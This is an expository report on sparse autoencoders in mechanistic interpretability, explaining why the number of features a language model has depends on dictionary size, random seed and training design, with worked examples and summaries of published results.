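# How many features does a neural network have? Conceptual relativity, quantifier variance and dictionary size

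## Features, sparse autoencoders and dictionary size

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by identifying its internal parts and what they do. Most researchers in the field take the basic parts to be features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "written in Arabic script" or "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that breaks the larger network's internal activity into a list of components. Researchers choose the length of this list, which could be 4,000 components or 4 million, so it remains unclear how many features the network has, or whether there is any such number.

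Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about ordinary objects. Hilary Putnam held that even the number of objects in a tiny world depends on which conceptual scheme we choose. Eli Hirsch developed a related view, quantifier variance, on which "there is" can mean different things in different languages.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation vector for each token. If the layer has 512 neurons, the vector has 512 entries, one per neuron, and one can picture it as an arrow in 512-dimensional space.

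The simplest way to count features would be to count neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The case against neurons has weakened since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAEs do, but a polysemantic neuron is still a poor candidate for a single feature.

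The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction in the space of activation vectors, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more that are almost at right angles. These directions overlap slightly, which causes interference. When one feature is active, a reading along an overlapping direction picks up a little of it. If features are rarely active, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, and the network can filter out most of the small false readings.

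In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks small enough to inspect can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions.

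Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie on two neurons, one each, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features are not in superposition. Researchers know which directions are the features in the toy models, because they put the features there, but they have to estimate them in a trained language model.

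### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE approximates an activation vector x with n entries as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, called the dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a latent, and the number of latents, m, is the dictionary size, which is usually much larger than n.

The encoder comes first. It gives every latent a score:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a grid of learned numbers with one row per latent, and b_enc is a learned list of offsets. The function σ sets low scores to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, does this to every negative number. The result f(x) is a list of m numbers, most of them zero, and a latent is active, or "fires", when its number is above zero.

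The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's score, sums the results and adds a fixed offset, b_dec.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activation vectors (8 billion of them in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

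L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, S, is a penalty for using too many latents, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Bricken and colleagues penalised the sum of the scores (the L1 penalty). Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) penalised the number of active latents directly in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. An SAE with more latents than dimensions could rebuild the same vector in endless ways, and the penalty favours those that use fewer latents.

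A very small case shows the arithmetic. Let the layer have two neurons (n = 2) and the dictionary three latents (m = 3), with directions of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also use:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder. A latent's raw score is then the dot product of x with its direction (the sum of the products of matching entries). If the input has only the first of three properties, at strength 2, then x = (2, 0) and the raw scores are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0). The error is zero and one latent is active. An input with only the second property, also at strength 2, is x = (−1, 1.73). This involves both neurons, but again only one latent is active, with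 f = (0, 2, 0).

When the first two properties occur together, each at strength 2, the activation vector is 2d₁ + 2d₂ = (1, 1.73), and the raw scores are 1, 1 and −2. The decoder returns d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), half of what it should be, with a squared error of 1. The error comes from interference, because each property cancels part of the other's score. If all three properties occur at equal strength, the three arrows cancel completely and x = (0, 0), as if none were present. The SAE rebuilds that vector perfectly while missing all three properties, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the properties that were present.

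With the L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the first input and 1.2 for the overlapping pair. The penalty also causes training to push scores slightly below their correct values. For example, scoring the first input at 1.95 instead of 2 would lower its loss to 0.1975. Later designs, including the one in *Gemma Scope*, determine whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

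### The researcher sets the dictionary size

The researcher sets the number of latents, m, before training begins, as the number of rows in W_enc and columns in W_dec. Training then adjusts the directions but does not determine how many latents there should be. In the small case above, a researcher who set m = 2 and kept only d₁ and d₂ would get no response to an input with just the third property, and a squared error of 4. Setting m = 4 would produce a fourth direction, although the example has only three properties.

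To isolate the effect of dictionary size, *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) trained a separate SAE for every combination of model, layer and size, and held the other training settings fixed within each family of models. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on activations from the same 512 neurons.

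The available computation also influences the choice of dictionary size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the number of latents that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation grew with that amount. Because this number depends on how much computation is used to train the SAE, it is hard to interpret as a fact about Claude.

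L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, and it measures how sparse the description is. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The smallest dictionary had 768 latents and an L0 of 35.2. The largest had 98,304 latents, 128 times as many, but an L0 of only 43.9. A bigger dictionary therefore mostly adds latents to choose from, and the average number active on each token changes little. Like dictionary size, L0 does not measure the network alone, because it depends on λ. For each layer and dictionary size, Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs with different values of L0.

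### Latents and features

A latent is part of the SAE, while a feature, if there are such things, belongs to the network under study. Many papers use "feature" for both, and Lieberum and colleagues adopted the word "latent" to distinguish them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points to a second ambiguity. Researchers sometimes use "feature" for an internal component, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes for the property of the input that the component represents. In this report, a feature is the property, and a direction is how the network represents it.

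Latents can track something real in the network. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, Bricken and colleagues examined one that fires mainly on Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The latent's direction draws noticeably on 27 neurons, and no single neuron picks out Arabic script in the same way. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution from the activation vectors, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text.

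But the match between latents and features need not be one to one. The same latent stayed off on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and another Arabic-script latent fired on exactly those instances. We can't determine from the list of latents alone whether the network has one Arabic-script feature, which the SAE covers with two latents, or two features.

### Three meanings of "the number of features"

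Someone who reports the number of features in a model may have any of three quantities in mind.

The easiest count to state is the dictionary size m. When a paper reports millions of features, the number is often m. Leask and colleagues define it as setting the maximum number of distinct features an SAE can learn, so it is at best an upper limit. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 30 million latents across over 400 SAEs, and its developers warn that many of these latents probably overlap. Shi and colleagues describe such totals as "fitted dictionaries, rather than feature counts".

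The number of latents that ever fire is more informative. A latent is dead if it never fires on a large sample of text, and live otherwise. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens. The live counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
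| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The figures do not support treating the live count as the number of features in the network. The live count was still rising at the largest dictionary size, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. Shi and colleagues describe a case where it did. With one type of SAE, up to 90% of the latents in large dictionaries died until the developers added countermeasures, which lowered the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million. Dead latents can therefore result from flaws in training, so they do not necessarily show that the features have run out. Some latents counted as dead might also fire in a longer sample of text, since a latent for a very rare topic may not fire in a short one.

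Live latents are not always separate features, either. In a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported that he had repeated the experiment on another small model and found no dead latents. However, more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights. Counting each of them as a feature would mean counting more or less the same thing thousands of times.

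The number of features the network itself has, regardless of the dictionary trained on it, can't be determined from the width of a layer, because superposition allows more features than neurons. There is also no single agreed test for when a network has a feature. Shi and colleagues describe a network that stores two rare features in a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU can read both almost perfectly, while the best purely linear decoder never captures more than half of the variation in either. Whether that network has two readable features depends on which decoders we allow, even though the features were known from the start.

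The question "How many features does this model have?" is about the network's own features, and the dictionary size and live count are at most evidence for the answer. Researchers disagree about what sort of answer to expect. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume a definite number, M, which is unknown and probably very large, and distinguish it from the size m of any SAE. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition and suggest judging decompositions by how well they serve particular purposes, which would make any count relative to a purpose. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return a set of "true features", but allowed that the search for the correct number "may not be well-posed", in which case the question has no answer as it stands.

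## What changes when the dictionary grows

Researchers study the effect of dictionary size by training SAEs of different sizes on the same network and comparing their latents. Some latents in a larger dictionary are more specific versions of latents in a smaller one, some combine several of the smaller dictionary's latents, and some have no counterpart in it. Even two SAEs of the same size can have different latents if their random initial weights differ.

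### Splitting and merging

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for their one-layer model. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more. This is an example of feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a larger SAE replace one latent of a smaller SAE.

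Together, the three base64 latents cover the same tokens as the single latent did. One fires mainly on letters in base64 strings and another mainly on digits. The third seemed to have no pattern until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found readable text.

The division into letters and digits matches a difference in the model's predictions. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a one-digit token is never directly followed by another digit. As a result, the digit latent raises the probability that a digit comes next much less than the letter latent does. SAE training doesn't use the model's predictions, so this match is evidence that the SAE did not invent the distinction.

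The word "the" is a more extreme case. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that fire mainly on "the", each in a different context. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary has a latent for "the" in machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely.

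Bricken and colleagues found that latents could "both split and merge" from one dictionary size to the next. A latent in the larger dictionary might cover part of what each of two latents covered in the smaller one. Some boundaries between latents therefore change, so we can't always recover the smaller dictionary by grouping the larger one's latents. If latents only split, dictionaries of increasing size would form a tree, and each small dictionary would be a coarse summary of the larger ones.

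Splitting can also remove a general latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent for punctuation in general remains, although the general category may be the one that matters to the model's behaviour.

Bricken and colleagues explained splitting by conjecturing that an unlimited dictionary would return the "true features". On this view, the true features form tight clusters of similar features, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with a few general latents. If so, small dictionaries should lack detail but not whole topics, and latents should get closer to the basic units as the dictionary grows. Later experiments count against both expectations.

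### SAE stitching and novel latents

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and indivisible. To test for completeness, they developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from one SAE into another and measures the effect on the reconstruction. They applied it to their eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and to two from *Gemma Scope* for Gemma 2 2B.

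Because an SAE's output is a sum, the researchers can add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one by including its contribution:

x̂ = (the smaller SAE's reconstruction) + f_new(x) d_new

Here d_new is the new latent's direction and f_new(x) is its score. (The full method also mixes the two SAEs' offsets, which are nearly identical.) If the error falls, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably already had that information, and the sum includes it twice.

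Suppose the activation vector is (2, 3) and the smaller SAE reconstructs it as (2, 0), with a squared error of 9. Adding a latent with direction (0, 1) and a score of 3 reduces the error to zero. If the new latent instead has direction (1, 0) and a score of 2, the reconstruction becomes (4, 0) and the error rises to 13.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut based on cosine similarity. For two directions of length 1, this is their dot product: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers compared each latent in the larger SAE with every latent in the smaller one and took the highest similarity. If it was below a threshold, they classed the latent as novel:

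max over j of cos(d_new, d_j) < θ

The threshold θ is 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. Latents above it are called "reconstruction latents", and they represent much the same information as latents in the smaller SAE, often in a more specific form.

In an earlier forum post, Bussmann and Leask checked how well this shortcut works. They added each latent from the GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents separately to the dictionary of 768.

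| Class of latent | Adding it lowered the error | Adding it raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

About 96% of the novel latents lowered the error, so the smaller dictionary was missing information. Adding all 657 novel latents cut its error by almost 10%. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error, which means that many finer versions of old latents carry some new information too. The exact number of novel latents depends on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

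Cosine similarity between directions is also only one test of whether two latents match. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, it agreed well with how often similar latents fired together. But *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proved that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and always fire together.

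One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller dictionary fire on words such as "suggest" and "note" (similarity 0.35), "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and "protect" and "security" (0.30). None of these is a general version of "make sure". On inputs where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller SAE's average error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error rose by half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. A small dictionary can therefore miss a topic entirely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it covers the same topics as a large one, but less precisely.

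The next table gives the size, L0 and mean squared error of all ten SAEs. The GPT-2 and Gemma errors are not comparable, because the two models' activation vectors differ in scale.

| Model | Dictionary size | L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| GPT-2 Small | 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
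| GPT-2 Small | 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| GPT-2 Small | 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| GPT-2 Small | 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 41.5 | 1.59 |

The first doubling of the GPT-2 dictionary cut the error by 18% and the last by about 6%. Some of the early improvement may come from using more latents per token, since L0 rose from 35.2 to 42.4 over the first two doublings. After that L0 hardly changed, but the error kept falling. The table shows no size at which the dictionary is complete. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues mathematically that widening an SAE keeps refining its categories until every direction in the data has its own latent.

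Leask and colleagues also replaced latents in the smaller SAE with the reconstruction latents that resembled them. These swaps almost always lowered L0, because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. By adding the novel latents and then making the swaps, they could move in small steps from the 768-latent dictionary to the 12,288-latent one. The same procedure worked between the two Gemma dictionaries.

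Pooling all the dictionaries and removing near-duplicates gives no better a count of the network's features than the size of an ordinary dictionary, because the pool's size depends on the similarity threshold. Bussmann and Leask built such a pool by starting with the smallest GPT-2 dictionary, working upwards in size, and adding only latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything already in the pool. The pool reached about 40,000 latents and, after some retraining, had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But it needed many more active latents per token. At 10,485 latents, its L0 was 109.7, compared with about 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

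The effect of a larger dictionary also varies between networks. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, researchers taught several models facts about invented authors, then tried to make them forget one author by suppressing latents. They measured the overlap between the latents active on that author and those active on the others, where 1 means the two sets are identical. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 latents, the overlap fell from 0.94 to 0.33 in Llama 3.2 1B but stayed at 0.96 in GPT-2 Small. The extra latents helped separate the authors in Llama but not in GPT-2, which suggests that their content depends partly on the network.

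### Meta-SAEs and composed latents

Some reconstruction latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries resembled several latents of the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues suspected that these were composed latents, each standing for a combination of simpler features. In their example of coloured shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that a blue square activates one latent instead of two. The penalty on active latents favours the larger dictionary, even though it contains no new information.

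To look for composed latents, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE rebuilds each of these directions from a smaller list of "meta-latents":

d_i ≈ b + a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … 

Here d_i is the direction of one latent, each m is the direction of a meta-latent, each a is a score (most are zero), and b is an offset. The researchers trained the meta-SAE on the 49,152 directions from one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It has 2,304 meta-latents, and an average of 4 are active for each direction.

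A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system involved mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

To test whether such breakdowns make sense in general, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a description of each latent and meta-latent. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latents they best matched. It chose correctly for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents therefore carry information about the latents they make up. But the test was fairly easy, because the four wrong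 options were random latents. A description that fits any German physicist would be enough to pick out Einstein from four unrelated topics.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest directions from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions got only slightly worse. So many latents in the large dictionary are at least approximately combinations of latents in a small one, which counts against the expectation that latents become more basic as the dictionary grows.

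However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the 49,152 directions. As a rough guide, a reconstruction that captures 55% of a direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with it, barely above the 0.7 threshold for calling two GPT-2 latents similar. There are several possible explanations for the other 45%:

- It may contain what is specific to each latent, such as whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The Einstein latent would then be partly a combination and partly something new.
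- The meta-SAE may have been too small, or may have used too few meta-latents per direction. More meta-latents would explain more of the variance, but with 49,152 of them each latent could have its own, and the meta-SAE would explain everything without breaking anything down.
- Some of it may be noise from the training of the original SAE.

The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, so we don't know how much of a typical latent is a combination of others. It also does not show that the meta-latents are indivisible. Another SAE might break them down too, and a researcher would have to choose its size as well.

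How easily latents break down also depends on the training method. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 Large and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its directions. The penalty changed which latents the SAE learned, even though the dictionary size stayed fixed at 20,480. Where the ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", the new one had separate latents for its meanings "excessively" and "also". It also split a single latent for "let" into three, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission.

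The overall improvement was modest. The tendency of latents to fire together fell by 7.5%, and a score for how well short descriptions capture the latents rose by 7.6%, but reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. A stronger penalty made latents fire together more often than in the ordinary SAE and raised the error further. Levinson's results on the larger Gemma 2 9B were mixed and came from SAEs that had not finished training. These results give little reason to expect that a better training penalty alone would produce indivisible latents.

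### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Canonical units would also have to be unique, so two SAEs trained in the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. The network, the dictionary size and the training data, including its order, stayed the same.

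The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 500 in one SAE may match latent 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs paired it with the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7.

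In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two SAEs of about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them, or roughly 39,000. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs of 32,768 latents shared 42%. The shared fraction was almost the same when Paulo and Belrose looked for each latent's nearest neighbour instead of pairing latents one-to-one.

Training SAEs with more seeds reduced the number of unmatched latents, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched no matter how many SAEs were trained.

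Many of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning, though on average they were harder to describe than the shared ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A language model that saw only a description of this latent could tell 86.5% of the time which passages activated it. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have learned of this pattern.

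Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs that used the L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, which keep the k highest scores for each token and set the rest to zero. Among TopK SAEs, agreement fell with larger dictionaries and larger values of k, and rose with longer training. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found much higher agreement, 94%, when they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Their SAEs used the L1 penalty and were mostly smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, and their test required a match only between decoder directions.

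Bricken and colleagues had earlier compared SAEs for two one-layer networks trained from different seeds. They paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the networks' neurons. Similar latents can therefore appear even in different networks, although the match is far from perfect.

### Replications and newer SAE designs

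The largest follow-up is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the results are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues required a decoder similarity of only 0.7.

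They repeated the experiment with several newer designs. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
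| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU SAEs agree most but leave the most variance unexplained, so their agreement does not make them the best guide to the network. They may agree partly because they leave out the parts of the activation vectors that are hardest to break down consistently. Longer training did not remove the disagreement between TopK SAEs, as about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount.

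Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger. Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent trend when they compared TopK dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents in three models. In layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% between the smallest and largest size. In layer 4 of GPT-2, it fell from 22% to 9%. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models, it never exceeded about 4%, but the share of stable latents fell with size in all three layers they examined. Seed dependence appears in newer designs and in a larger model, but the effect of dictionary size on it varies by network and layer.

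Changes to training can make SAEs agree more. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the separate weights of the encoder and decoder, and reports a training method that significantly improves agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. According to the paper, SAEs can also agree merely because they started from the same weights, which is why Archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to examples in the data, had seemed unusually consistent.

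Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents fire less often than stable ones and that their descriptions more often concern spelling, such as words that start with "Div". Descriptions of stable latents more often concern phrases and grammatical constructions. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Most of the information that matters for prediction is therefore in the latents that SAEs tend to agree on.

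Stable latents also seem to reflect what the network has learned. When the researchers trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, almost all the stability disappeared. Many latents still had descriptions that scored well, so a clear description alone is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to a feature of the network.

Unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but as a group they occupy much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so they are not simply noise. Each SAE seems to divide that region differently.

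To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. They spread the directions of 80 features across the whole space and squeezed the other 20 into a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but divided it differently each time, so a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Disagreement between SAEs therefore doesn't prove that a network has no definite set of features, since these SAEs disagreed about a dataset built from exactly 100.

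## Why larger dictionaries keep finding more features

If a network had a fixed list of features and an SAE learned them one at a time, a large enough dictionary would run out of new ones to learn. None of the dictionaries in the previous section clearly reached that point. Networks may have a very large number of features, but the training loss can also produce new latents without new features, by combining simple features, making exceptions to general ones, or cutting continuous ones into pieces.

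### Composition

The earlier example of coloured shapes shows how much a composed latent can save. Suppose the network represents each of the three colours and three shapes by a direction of length 1, and all six directions are at right angles to each other. The activation vector for a blue square is b + s, the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square". Its length is √2, or about 1.41, by Pythagoras's theorem.

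A dictionary with one latent per property rebuilds this vector with two active latents, each with a score of 1. A dictionary with one latent per combination uses only its "blue square" latent. That latent's direction also has length 1, so its score must be √2.

| | Six simple latents | Nine composed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of scores (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

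Both dictionaries are perfectly accurate, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. The penalty is lower for the nine composed latents, whether it counts active latents or adds up their scores.

A standard encoder can produce these scores. The "blue circle" latent partly matches a blue square because both are blue, so the encoder has to keep that latent at zero. If each encoder row is twice the latent's direction and each offset is −√2, the "blue square" latent scores √2 and the other eight score zero.

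The number of combinations grows quickly. If the shapes also come in three sizes, there are nine simple properties and 27 combinations. The composed dictionary then lowers the L1 penalty from 3 to 1.73. A researcher who saw only the 27 latents could not tell from the count that the network used nine directions.

Composed latents can also crowd out real features. Suppose a dictionary has three latents, features A and B often occur together, and a third feature, C, is rare and occurs alone. The SAE could learn one latent per feature, or it could ignore C and learn "A alone", "B alone" and "A with B". With λ = 0.1, the composed latent lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time A and B occur together. Ignoring C raises the loss by 0.9 each time C occurs, because it leaves a squared error of 1, whereas a latent for C would have added only 0.1 to the loss. Ignoring C therefore gives the lower loss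 if A and B occur together more than about 15 times as often as C. Frequencies in ordinary text differ by far more than that, so an SAE can learn combinations of common features before it has learned all the rare ones. This would explain why larger dictionaries contain both composed latents and novel ones.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary has a separate latent for every activation vector. Such a dictionary would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, but it would explain nothing about the network.

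### Absorption

Some features imply others. Every pig is a mammal, for example, and the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that SAEs trained on such features tend to learn a general latent that stops firing where a more specific latent fires. The specific latent takes on the general feature's direction. They call this feature absorption.

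Their proof is short. Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures the degree of absorption:

- The general latent has encoder row g − δs and decoder direction g.
- The specific latent has encoder row s and decoder direction s + δg.

On the word "short", the activation vector is g + s. The general latent's score is 1 − δ and the specific latent's is 1, so the decoder returns (1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the scores is 2 − δ. Training can therefore lower the penalty by raising δ to 1, at which point the "starts with S" latent is silent on "short". (The proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than 1. If its length has to stay at 1, the sum falls from 2 to √2, the same saving as for the blue square.)

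Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE had the right number of latents in both cases, so knowing the number of features is not enough to find them.

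Absorption can also be partial. In one variant, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The general latent had a score of 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone but 0.67 when both features were present.

To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letters of words, a task with known answers. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a direction in activation space to separate tokens starting with that letter from all others. They then found the latent in each *Gemma Scope* SAE that best matched the probe. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

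In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seems to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 means firing on every such token and on nothing else. But it does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When the researchers set latent 1085's score to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply, and no other latent had a comparable effect. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, setting its score to zero had little effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information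 that latent 1085 had absorbed.

This differs from ordinary feature splitting, which occurs in another of these SAEs. It has two latents for words that start with L, one for capitals and one for lower case. Together they cover the same words as a single "starts with L" latent would, and a researcher can count them as one feature or two. The exceptions to "starts with S" follow no such rule, so nobody could predict them from the latent's apparent meaning.

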